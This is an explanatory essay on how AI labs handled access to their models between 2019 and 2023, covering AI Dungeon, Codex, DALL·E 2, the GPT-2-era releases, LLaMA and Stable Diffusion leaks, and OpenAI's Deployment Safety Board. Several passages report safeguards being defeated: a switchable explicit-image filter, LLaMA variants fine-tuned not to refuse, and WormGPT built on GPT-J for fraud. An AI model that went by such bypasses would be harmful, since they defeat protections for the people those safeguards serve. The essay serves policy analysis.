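Monitoring also let Latitude's staff read players' private stories. They reviewed flagged stories, and if a flag seemed correct, they might read the player's other stories too. Many of these stories were extremely personal. One player told Vice that they used the game to deal with having been sexually abused as a child. Meanwhile, a security researcher had found a flaw that exposed every story in the game. In a sample of 188,000 stories, 31% contained sexually explicit words.

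In May 2021, about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon players' stories appeared on 4chan, an anonymous forum. *Taskup Data Incident*, published by the game's developer, Latitude, traces them to a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. OpenAI had passed on the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. Latitude wanted to warn its players, but OpenAI had to approve its announcements and took longer than Latitude would have liked. Latitude also blames its own lawyers for part of the delay. This is Latitude's side of a dispute with a former supplier. Even so, work meant to protect children had leaked players' private writing, a risk that does not arise when people run a model on their own computers.

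Latitude stopped reading players' stories in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reports that it also began sending any request that triggered OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own, slower models. Latitude later replaced OpenAI as its main supplier. OpenAI's control over what GPT-3 wrote could not stop a customer from sending the same request to another model.

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI at the time, recalls in a 2025 New York Times essay (reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*) that the company debated for months before prohibiting all erotic uses of its models. He writes that the main worry was how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, which OpenAI had no tools to manage safely. In November 2021, the company gave the narrower explanation that its system could not reliably tell harmful sexual content from acceptable content. Both may be true,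 but the 2021 statement is better evidence of what OpenAI was thinking then, because Adler was writing when emotional dependence on chatbots was in the news.

OpenAI still faced this difficulty in March 2026, when it dropped the plan to allow erotica for adults that it had announced in October 2025. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported that the company did so partly because its system for estimating users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time.

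The episode gives some support for structured access. Within weeks of deciding to act, OpenAI forced a change to a game with about 20,000 daily players, which it could not have done while the game ran on GPT-2. But it had exempted the game from its filters, and it didn't act until about nine months after the game began using GPT-3.

### The risk analysis for Codex

OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning a GPT model on public computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, includes a section on hazards. OpenAI published this section partly to encourage other researchers to analyse the effects of their work in the same detail. A year later, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues described the hazard analysis method more fully in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). They adapted a technique engineers use for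 aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people.

The team first tested what Codex could do, because estimating how likely a model is to help build a weapon requires knowing how well it programs. Codex handled two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It failed every test that required several processes to run at once without interfering with one another.

The team then listed hazards and rated each one for severity, from 1 (catastrophic, such as a death) to 4 (minor), and for likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Each combination corresponds to a decision. A hazard rated 2B is unacceptable, and the company should stop operations until it has dealt with the hazard. One rated 2C is undesirable, and senior managers must decide whether to accept it. The paper gives three simplified examples.

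| Hazard | Mark before controls | Main controls | Mark after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex makes it easier for hostile groups to build weapons systems | 1E, acceptable with management review | Limits on requests and on some kinds of code | 3E, acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that treats groups of people unfairly | 2B, unacceptable | Usage rules, blocked outputs, better data | 2C, undesirable |
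| Codex adds new bugs to code that already has some | 2B, unacceptable | Security checks, training, documentation | 2C, undesirable |

Only the weapons example involves misuse, and Codex was so poor at large engineering problems that the controls made no difference to the decision. The unfair code and the bugs were more pressing problems. Even with every control in place, a senior manager had to accept the risk, and the paper does not report who did so or why.

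The improved marks are also uncertain, because both sets of marks were expert judgements made with little data on how often anything went wrong. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that how far each control reduces a risk is "still an open question". They recommended rate limits as a primary safeguard until a company was confident that it had dealt with the hazards, even if this held back honest developers. That was cautious, but OpenAI's cap on output length had also seemed cautious and turned out to have little effect on violations.

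This was still a big improvement on the short list of dangers that OpenAI published with GPT-2 in February 2019. The team tied each danger to something they had tested and set out what would count as too much risk. But outsiders could not use these criteria to check the release of Codex when OpenAI opened the model to invited users in August 2021, because the criteria did not appear until July 2022.

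### DALL·E 2 and its first users

OpenAI let businesses use GPT-3 while researchers were still investigating its biases. When a journalist asked whether that made sense, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team agreed that the company had done both in parallel and said that "maybe that should change for future models", according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

OpenAI started more slowly with DALL·E 2, an image generator. In April 2022 it gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and published a document on the model's risks. The document warned that people could use such models to make deceptive images, and that convincing fakes could affect how much people trusted real pictures. Restrictions on DALL·E 2's users could not prevent an indirect harm that the document also acknowledged, which was that a successful preview might encourage others to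 invest in the same technology.

OpenAI had removed the most explicit images from DALL·E 2's training data (BigDATAwire, 2022), so it had been more careful on this point than with GPT-3. It prohibited violent, adult and political images, and used filters to reject requests that seemed to break the rules. It also asked the first users not to share realistic images that included faces.

OpenAI's figures for the first weeks of DALL·E 2 are more useful than anything it published about GPT-3, because they include a rough total. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made more than 3 million images by 18 May. Of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, fewer than 0.05% were flagged as possible violations, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, there would have been at most about 1,500 flagged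 images and 450 confirmed violations.

This is a low rate, but OpenAI had picked most of these users because it trusted them, and they knew it was monitoring them. The figures also leave out violations that nobody flagged. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (June 2022) called the result very positive when reporting OpenAI's decision to let users share realistic faces.

After a cautious phase of about six weeks with a few hundred users, OpenAI widened access to DALL·E 2 quickly. It began admitting up to 1,000 people a week in May and opened a paid version to many more in July. By September anyone could sign up, and 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Even if violations had stayed as rare as they were among the first users, that volume could have meant up to 300 confirmed violations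 a day. By November, when OpenAI let developers build DALL·E into their own products, users were making more than 4 million images a day (OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022)).

### How the checks on developers loosened

OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3 on 18 November 2021, letting developers in supported countries start experimenting immediately. OpenAI (2021) credited better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter. In the same announcement, OpenAI tightened its content rules, banning sexual material, political campaigning, spam, malware and several other categories. Developers still needed approval before launching a product.

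OpenAI dropped that requirement in stages the following autumn. From 25 October 2022, developers could launch as soon as they had submitted their product for review, provided it complied with the rules. The registration form also required them to send OpenAI an identifier for each of their users, which would have helped the company trace abuse inside a product like AI Dungeon. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped asking developers to register their products at all.

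In a notice quoted in the developer forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI said that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively than registration and cause developers less trouble. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reported that when journalists asked in March 2023, the company said it had approved "the overwhelming majority" of products during vetting.

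A high approval rate can mean that the review was a waste of time, or that it worked because people with bad products knew they would fail and either did not apply or changed their products first. OpenAI could have tested which explanation was right by comparing misuse before and after the change, but it published no such comparison. With the change, it came to rely much more on catching misuse that had already started. In AI Dungeon's case, monitoring had exposed the problem, but only after players had been generating the stories for months.

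### Safety and revenue

Critics immediately noticed that OpenAI was charging for the kind of model it had recently called dangerous. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened with that contrast. TechTalks reported clear signs that the research laboratory was becoming, at least in part, a product company. In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft, its main investor, an exclusive license to GPT-3's underlying technology. The exclusivity was a commercial term, although trusting one large company with a model and not the public is also consistent with safety.

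Critics gained more material in January 2025, when Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology and admitted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead (Fortune (2025)). The timing suggests that competition influenced how much of its technology OpenAI wanted to share, but it is poor evidence of what the company believed about GPT-3 five years earlier.

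OpenAI replies that it never hid the commercial motive. In 2020 it listed revenue first among its reasons for offering the API, and when the US government later asked for views on open weights, OpenAI repeated that it had "several motivations" for the API. A company can easily want both to make money and to prevent misuse, and an API is a reasonable way to attempt both. Developers much preferred the versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, which were also less likely to produce harmful text. Rate limits meant to stop spammers also helped customers control their bills.

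OpenAI's decision to keep the weights reveals little about its motives, since a company that cared only about revenue would have kept them too. The controls are more informative, because some of them drove customers away. Bakz Awan, who made YouTube videos about GPT-3, thought that OpenAI had "intentionally stunted growth" with its waiting list and deserved credit for accepting less money (*OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021)). But Awan was an enthusiast, and a waiting list also helps a company that is short of computing power. The bans on tweet generators and erotica are better evidence, because people plainly wanted both and OpenAI could have charged for them. OpenAI was willing to turn away business for the sake of safety, but it was least strict with AI Dungeon, which it exempted while using it to advertise GPT-3.

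## How laboratories differed over similar models

OpenAI's motives are hard to judge from its own record, because most of its restrictions also suited its business. Other organisations had similar models at about the same time, and some published what others kept back. When two groups treat nearly the same model differently, its dangers are much the same for both, so the difference must come from how each group saw those dangers or from what else it wanted.

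### Models like GPT-2 in 2019

Several groups trained models of GPT-2's kind while OpenAI was still withholding the full version. OpenAI had no power to stop them from publishing.

| Group and model | Date | Form of release | Stated reason | Other likely motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI: Grover | May 2019 | Training code, smaller models and detectors; largest model on request until September | Defenders need a strong generator to study | An influential paper; avoiding a quarrel with colleagues |
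| Hugging Face: its own GPT-2-style model | May 2019 | Larger versions held until OpenAI released its own | Following OpenAI's lead | Fairness to OpenAI; avoiding controversy |
| NVIDIA: model with 8.3 billion parameters | August 2019 | Training code, no weights | None known | Avoiding bad publicity; selling chips |
| Salesforce: CTRL | September 2019 | Weights and code | Reproducible science; doubts about self-regulation | Attention for the largest public model |

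Grover was in one respect more dangerous than GPT-2, because Rowan Zellers and his team had trained it specifically to write news. Given a headline and a web address, it wrote a matching article. The team nevertheless withheld only the largest models for generating text.

Zellers defended this in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. The largest model had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could afford to build a bigger one. Grover could also detect its own articles with 92% to 97% accuracy, and he thought researchers needed the strongest available generator to prepare for more harmful ones. The team gave the largest model to more than 30 research groups after light vetting. Zellers told Shevlane that he looked up applicants' names on Google and that a university email address helped.

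Zellers did not think the public should worry about Grover, but his group withheld the largest model for about four months, much as a group that took the danger seriously might have done. He held it back partly because publishing it might "rub people the wrong way".

Two companies also followed OpenAI in holding back larger models, without fully sharing its fears. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that publishing a large model before OpenAI did would have been unfair, because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that staff expected OpenAI to release its model soon anyway. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a small version of its text generator. It wrote that people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but that it respected colleagues who had thought hard about the issue.

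NVIDIA's decision looks the least like caution about misuse. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary et al., 2019) described a model more than five times the size of GPT-2, and NVIDIA published the training code but not the weights. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee in Shevlane's interviews, said NVIDIA withheld the weights to avoid bad publicity. Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated GPT-2, thought a high school student with enough money could use the code to train such a model, so a company worried about misuse would be unlikely to publish it. NVIDIA sells the chips that this training requires, so it had a good reason to publish the code and much less reason to publish a finished model.

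Salesforce published its model, CTRL, in full. The model responded to "control codes", labels that set the kind of text it wrote, including posts in the style of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. The codes made the model easier to steer, and critics had argued that GPT-2 would be of little use to propagandists partly because it was hard to steer. *CTRL* (2019) explains that the team imagined ways people might misuse the model and had experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and other groups, review the plan before release. The team also published a code of conduct, which it admitted had no legal force, and an email address where users could report what they were doing with the model, though people with bad intentions were unlikely to do so.

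Salesforce did more visible checking than some of the groups that withheld their models. It looked into the risk and gave its reasons for publishing, which is most of what one could ask of a careful developer at the time. Its weakest point was not contacting OpenAI's policy team before publishing a model that made OpenAI's delay largely pointless.

Large companies found it easier than universities to hold models back. Shevlane points out that they had internal reviewers who could block a paper, as well as lawyers and publicity staff whose job was to look out for problems. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard did not publish a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained in 2019 for work on detecting synthetic text. Facebook also kept back Pluribus, a poker program, because people could have used it to cheat online. In early 2020 Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion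 parameters, but did not release the weights. Cameron attributed this to concern about generated text. But the companies made such decisions quietly, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers involved.

### Why withholding does not prove caution

A laboratory may keep a model private because it fears misuse or embarrassment, wants to avoid the cost of running the model for the public, or hopes to keep rivals from learning how it works. Since any of these motives could lead it to withhold the model, its other choices are better evidence of which motive it had.

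| Motive | What the laboratory would be willing to share | What would change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of misuse | Findings about risk, and access for trusted testers | Evidence of little harm, better safeguards, or a similar model already in public hands |
| Fear for its reputation | Papers and code, but nothing the public can try | A rival releasing first and surviving the criticism |
| Cost of running the model | The weights, because other people would then pay to run it | Cheaper computing or paying customers |
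| Commercial secrecy | As little as possible about how the model works | The model losing its commercial value |

NVIDIA's choice fits the second row. Companies usually have several of these motives at once, and the first two are particularly hard to separate because a rival's release weakens both. A model that adds little to what people can already download or use does less harm and attracts less blame.

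Records written at the time can help, especially if staff did not expect outsiders to read them. Knowing what a laboratory gave up can also help. The costly-signals argument applies here too, although a company can also give up a lot to protect its reputation.

The same difficulty runs through the better-known decisions of the next four years.

| Model | Date | Form of release | Stated reason | Other likely motives |
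|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena, Google | January 2020 | Paper only | Safety and bias | Reputation |
| LaMDA, Google | May 2021 | Stage demonstration | Accuracy and risk of misuse | Reputation; protecting search advertising |
| GPT-J, EleutherAI | June 2021 | Open weights | Safety research needs large models | Belief in open source; prestige |
| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2021, a year after training | Paper only | None known for the delay | Secrecy; time for testing |
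| OPT-175B, Meta | May 2022 | Weights on request | Access for researchers | Recruitment; weakening rivals' lead |
| Imagen, Google | May 2022 | Paper only | Misuse, bias and flawed training data | Reputation |
| Stable Diffusion, Stability AI | August 2022 | Hosted, then open weights | Wide access | Attracting users and investors |
| Galactica, Meta | November 2022 | Open weights and a demo | Help for scientists | Prestige |
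| LLaMA, Meta | February 2023 | Weights on request | Research access with some protection against misuse | Recruitment; weakening rivals' lead |
| Claude, Anthropic | March 2023, about a year after training | Held back, then chat page and API | Safety research; not speeding up competition | No product ready to sell |

### Google's chatbots and image generator

Google had a strong chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) introduced Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on social media conversations. They wrote that Google would not offer a public demo yet because of difficulties with safety and bias, but that it might share the model itself in the coming months.

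The best account of what happened inside Google is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Meena's developers had wanted a limited release like GPT-2's. Gaurav Nemade, a Meena product manager, said that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. They gave staff the same reason that Google gave the public. A company spokesman was vaguer, saying that reviewers had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years", according to 9to5Google (2023).

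As Meena grew into a more powerful chatbot called LaMDA, two of the researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, kept asking Google to let outside researchers use it, to build it into the company's voice assistant and to offer a public demo. Google instead played two prerecorded conversations at its 2021 conference, in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, personally asked the two men to stay but would not promise a release. They left late in 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which offered its own chatbots to the public the following year.

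Losing them hurt Google, so its reluctance was real. But Fox Business also reports that executives worried about the company's reputation and its search advertising, which produced most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Google had already been through a damaging dispute over research on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its work on AI ethics, said the company fired her in 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the subject. Google denied firing her and said the paper was not rigorous enough.

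In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, Google staff asked at a company-wide meeting whether the company was falling behind (9to5Google (2022)). Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported. Two months later Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA. It said there was now a lot of excitement about such products and it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

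Google also said, plausibly, that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate. The timing still suggests that a competitor's success influenced Google more than any safety test did. Google was probably reluctant to release chatbots mostly because it worried about its reputation. One reason to think so is that Dean told employees this. The AI Principles also gave managers a respectable reason to say no, and some managers may well have believed in the principles.

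The case for caution is stronger for Imagen, Google's image generator. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) gives unusually specific reasons for not releasing the code or a demo. People could use the model for harassment and misinformation. Part of its training data came from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In small tests by Google, Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and in professions that matched Western gender stereotypes.

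Google described Imagen's design in detail, which suggests that it did not withhold the model to keep its methods secret. It also gave up a commercial opportunity, since human judges preferred Imagen's pictures to those of OpenAI's DALL·E 2. Google could have started by giving access to a few trusted users, as OpenAI had done the month before. It said it would look for a way to let outsiders audit such models without unrestricted access, but in the meantime nobody outside the company could check its findings.

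A few weeks later, Google published the weights of its Switch Transformer models, the largest of which had 1.6 trillion parameters. The Algorithmic Bridge welcomed this but noted that most of Google's AI remained private. Google had trained the Switch Transformer models to fill in gaps in text, so they were poorly suited to conversation or to writing at length. Google released them despite their size but held back models that could hold conversations or generate images, which is consistent with fear of either misuse or embarrassment.

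### DeepMind's year of silence about Gopher

DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020 and announced it in December 2021. OpenAI's nine-month delay over GPT-2 had caused an uproar, but DeepMind's longer delay drew almost no criticism because hardly anyone outside the company knew Gopher existed.

DeepMind must have spent part of the year testing Gopher, which it measured on 152 tasks. It published a long analysis of the model's biases and a separate paper on the risks of language models, a more thorough account than OpenAI had given with GPT-2. But this account came too late to help anyone prepare during 2021, and DeepMind did not publish the weights.

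DeepMind's silence about Gopher would have slowed imitators more than OpenAI's approach to GPT-2 did, because OpenAI published a paper describing what GPT-2 could do and roughly how to build it. But by the time DeepMind finished training Gopher, OpenAI had already shown with GPT-3 that making such models larger worked, so there was less left to hide. No public record from the period shows why DeepMind waited. In January 2023 Demis Hassabis told Time magazine that the company might have to share less, and complained of "freeloaders", including nation states, who read other people's research without contributing any. His remarks mixed commercial and security concerns, and came more than a year after the Gopher paper.

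### Claude

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. There is good reason to believe that it had such a model, because in April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT appeared, it published a paper about a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters.

Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, explaining that the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. Google began letting the public try Bard a week later. Both companies had held back a capable chatbot and then released one within four months of ChatGPT, so their behaviour looks almost identical from the outside.

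Google had a famous name and an enormous advertising business to protect. Anthropic was a young company that few people had heard of, and a popular product would have helped it raise money. Because Anthropic had fewer other reasons to wait, its delay is stronger evidence of caution than Google's.

CSET's researchers treated Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a costly signal, because the company had given up the chance to set off the excitement that ChatGPT later caused. This is broadly right, but the sacrifice is easy to exaggerate in hindsight. OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular, so Anthropic could not have known in the summer of 2022 how much it was giving up. Anthropic also had little experience of running a product. It explained the decision publicly only when it released Claude, so the delay could not have reassured its competitors while it was happening.

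Anthropic also worried mainly that it would provoke other companies to move faster. Its delay in releasing Claude shows that it was willing to give up an early lead for safety, but reveals little about how likely it thought spammers or propagandists were to misuse the model.

### The case for publishing

Connor Leahy, the student who decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, helped found EleutherAI in 2020. In June 2021 this group of volunteers published GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They had trained it with computing power donated by Google, which had not released its own language model, LaMDA.

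EleutherAI argued in a short essay that safety researchers needed the weights of large models to study how they worked inside, and that some abilities appeared only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were safe enough to study openly. It wanted this research to happen before someone built a dangerous model.

The essay's other main argument is that withholding weights achieves very little. EleutherAI claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because readers then knew that simply building a bigger model would work. It also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of people would cause more than 99% of the harm. It argued that these people could afford to train their own models, so restrictions would mostly hinder honest researchers. It described commercial APIs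 as close to "security theatre", a way for companies to look responsible while giving up almost nothing.

EleutherAI would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times larger than GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

The argument about research was sound. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere used GPT-J to study where a language model stores facts and how to change them, which they could not have done with GPT-3 through an API. The argument about harm depends on the 99% figure, for which the essay offers no evidence. The figure may be right for catastrophes or government propaganda. It is much less convincing for fraud and harassment, which people with no money or training can commit if they are given the tool.

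In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a notoriously racist 4chan board and used it to make more than 30,000 posts there. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a program for writing fraudulent emails that was sold on a criminal forum and apparently based on GPT-J. EleutherAI had released GPT-J for anyone to download, so it could not cut off either user. Neither case is evidence of much harm, since the board was already offensive and nobody has published a count of WormGPT's victims. But the seller of WormGPT had evidently found it easier to use a free model than to train one.

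Meta moved towards openness more slowly. In May 2022 it offered OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, to researchers who applied, along with its code and the logbooks its staff had kept during training, according to IEEE Spectrum. Joelle Pineau, a director of Meta's AI research, expected researchers to build other language systems on it instead of starting from scratch. She already supported open research, and had led the effort to get authors at the NeurIPS conference to share their code. Meta also lost little by giving the model away, because it did not sell access to language models as its competitors did.

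Meta's handling of Galactica, its model for scientific text, shows how a company can respond to public embarrassment without doing much about misuse. In November 2022 users of the demo got it to produce confidently worded nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space. Meta soon took down the demo but left the weights available. This stopped casual visitors from generating mistakes to post on Twitter, but anyone who wanted to flood journals with fake papers could still use the model.

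### What the two leaks revealed

A leak can serve as a natural experiment because it makes a restricted model public at a time the developer did not choose. If the restrictions had been preventing harm, some of that harm should appear after the leak. Stable Diffusion leaked in August 2022 and LLaMA in March 2023, but neither leak provides a clean test.

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights later the same month, as planned, so the leak made the model public only slightly early. Users of 4chan were soon using it to make fake nude pictures of celebrities. The official version included an explicit-image filter that anyone with a little programming knowledge could switch off.

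In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse, reported that it had found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark web forum within a month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of these and judged 2,978 to be criminal. Offenders could make such images on their own computers with openly available models, the best known of which was Stable Diffusion, so no company could see their requests.

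Releasing open weights very probably led to some of this abuse, because the main hosted services blocked sexual images and could ban people who asked for them. The leak of Stability AI's model caused almost none of it, because the company would have published the model within days anyway. It is uncertain how much abuse a more cautious decision would have prevented, since another group might have published a similar model later.

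Stability AI had less excuse for being surprised than most early developers. It trained Stable Diffusion on images from LAION-5B, a larger successor to the collection on which Google had partly trained Imagen. Three months before Stable Diffusion's release, Google had publicly cited the pornography in that older collection as a reason not to release Imagen. In November 2022 Stability AI released a new version after filtering explicit images from the training data, but many users kept the old version, which the company could not withdraw.

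LLaMA's weights became public largely by accident. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little success, but said it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks.

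Within weeks, researchers at Stanford University had fine-tuned the smallest version of the model to follow instructions for less than $600, and by May others were sharing versions trained not to refuse requests. This confirmed that safeguards added by fine-tuning are easy to remove. There is no public count of frauds or propaganda campaigns that relied on the leaked files, so it is unclear how often anyone used the altered models to hurt people.

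Even a clear rise in machine-written spam that spring would be hard to blame on LLaMA. OpenAI had opened an API for ChatGPT on 1 March, two days before the leak, and released GPT-4 on 14 March, and text does not normally reveal which model wrote it. The comparison also ended early, because on 18 July Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and use it in most commercial products. Meta evidently did not regard the leak as a disaster, but it had also seen how many developers wanted to build on its models, which may have influenced the decision just as much.

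The lack of documented harm is weak evidence that no harm occurred. Investigators found the child abuse images because offenders shared them where the charity could see them, but a fraudster who uses LLaMA to write a convincing email has no reason to tell anyone.

### How far shared rules spread

Soon after it announced GPT-2, OpenAI tried to get other laboratories to agree on common rules. In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner where researchers and corporate managers discussed whether companies should check papers for possible malicious uses before publishing them. The guests could not agree. A Partnership employee told Shevlane that one guest, who had recently designed the review process at a major industrial laboratory, left keen to find out whether to add such a check.

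By that November several companies were trying out ideas from the project. Solaiman and colleagues list Salesforce's review of CTRL and a deepfake-detection contest that Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon designed with advice from a Partnership committee. These were modest steps. After its review, Salesforce published CTRL in full, although OpenAI would have preferred it to delay.

The Partnership on AI published six recommendations in May 2021. It asked researchers to disclose more about the possible effects of their work, and research leaders to consider those effects earlier and praise staff who pointed out harmful ones. It also asked conferences and journals to consider such effects in peer review. The recommendations did not specify how dangerous a model had to be before a laboratory should keep it private, so EleutherAI and Google could both have followed them and still made opposite decisions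 about release the next month.

In June 2022, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models, reached a more specific agreement and published joint principles for deploying such models. The companies said developers should publish rules against misuse and enforce them with measures such as rate limits, filters and monitoring. They said developers should also test their models for unintended harm, document known weaknesses and share what they learn. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's cloud division issued statements of support.

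These principles were sensible and described fairly well what OpenAI was already doing with GPT-3. They were also easy for the three companies to accept, because all sold access through an API and could enforce rules on their own servers. Developers who published weights could not enforce rules this way. Meta did not sign, and Stability AI published Stable Diffusion less than three months later.

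## Internal records and sworn testimony from OpenAI

Outsiders know an unusual amount about how OpenAI made decisions, mainly because its leaders fell out with one another. In November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled the company fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, and several former executives and directors testified under oath.

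The public evidence varies in quality. Documents from the time are usually the best, because they were written before anyone knew how things would turn out, but OpenAI has kept most of the relevant ones private. Witnesses who testify under oath can be prosecuted for lying, but they rely on memory. People also rely on memory in memoirs, interviews and podcasts, where they don't face that penalty. Journalism often relies on unnamed sources.

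### The split over GPT-3

The first known dispute inside OpenAI over a product release was about GPT-3. Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, had led work on the model. He left in December 2020, six months after OpenAI began selling access to it, and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021.

The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), based largely on interviews with people from OpenAI, describes a company divided into camps. Amodei and others who worried about safety thought OpenAI was opening GPT-3 to customers too soon, while product staff wanted to press ahead.

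Looking back in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei gave a different account. He denied that his group had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because it objected to selling GPT-3, noting that he had helped to commercialise the model himself. He said the disagreement was about how to do such things carefully and honestly, and that he thought it more productive to start a company than to keep arguing with someone else's vision. OpenAI's announcement of his departure at the time was blander. The company predicted that his new project would probably focus less on product development and more on research.

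These accounts are reasonably consistent. They suggest a quarrel about pace and trust, but none shows that Amodei's group had found a particular kind of misuse that OpenAI was ignoring. Anthropic has also had a reason to emphasise principle ever since, because a reputation for caution helps it recruit staff and win customers.

### The Deployment Safety Board

In 2021, after Amodei's group had left, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a formal check before releases, for which the Deployment Safety Board was responsible. This board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the whole company and could dismiss its chief executive.

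The fullest description of the safety board's review comes from Microsoft (2023), a public statement written for the British government's AI safety summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go to the board before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Staff prepared detailed papers on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of adversarial tests and sometimes of outside evaluations. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, where it could add filters and other safeguards.

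This was a sensible design that anticipated the frontier safety frameworks by about two years. But Microsoft's statement confirmed only that GPT-4 had gone through the process, and did not give the thresholds, the board's members or the outcome of any review. Nobody outside the two companies could tell which models needed approval or whether the safety board had ever refused one.

Two OpenAI insiders were not very impressed by its safety practices. Helen Toner, a director from 2021 to 2023, testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She also compared making AI models to alchemy, because there was no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe. Both remarks come from courtroom notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI's governance staff in 2022, told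 The New York Times that the company had safety procedures but that they rarely seemed to slow anything down.

### Microsoft's test in India

The newspaper's June 2024 article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, included one specific example from Kokotajlo. He said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. The board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and it did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering the product more widely.

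This account was second-hand, and Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied it, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article. A reader could fairly have dismissed the story based on what was public that week.

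Later evidence supports Kokotajlo's account. Microsoft reportedly soon reversed its denial and acknowledged a small test with an early version of GPT-4. In 2025 Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described the test in a book about Altman based on insiders' accounts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of her reporting, says that Altman did not tell the directors about it. TBPN Digest (2025) adds that neither he nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, mentioned the breach during a six-hour board meeting, and that an independent director heard about it in a hallway afterwards.

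Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified under oath in 2026 that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the safety board evaluated it. AIChief reported that she did not think this model posed much of a risk. The precedent concerned her because she wanted reliable safety procedures in place before the technology became more powerful.

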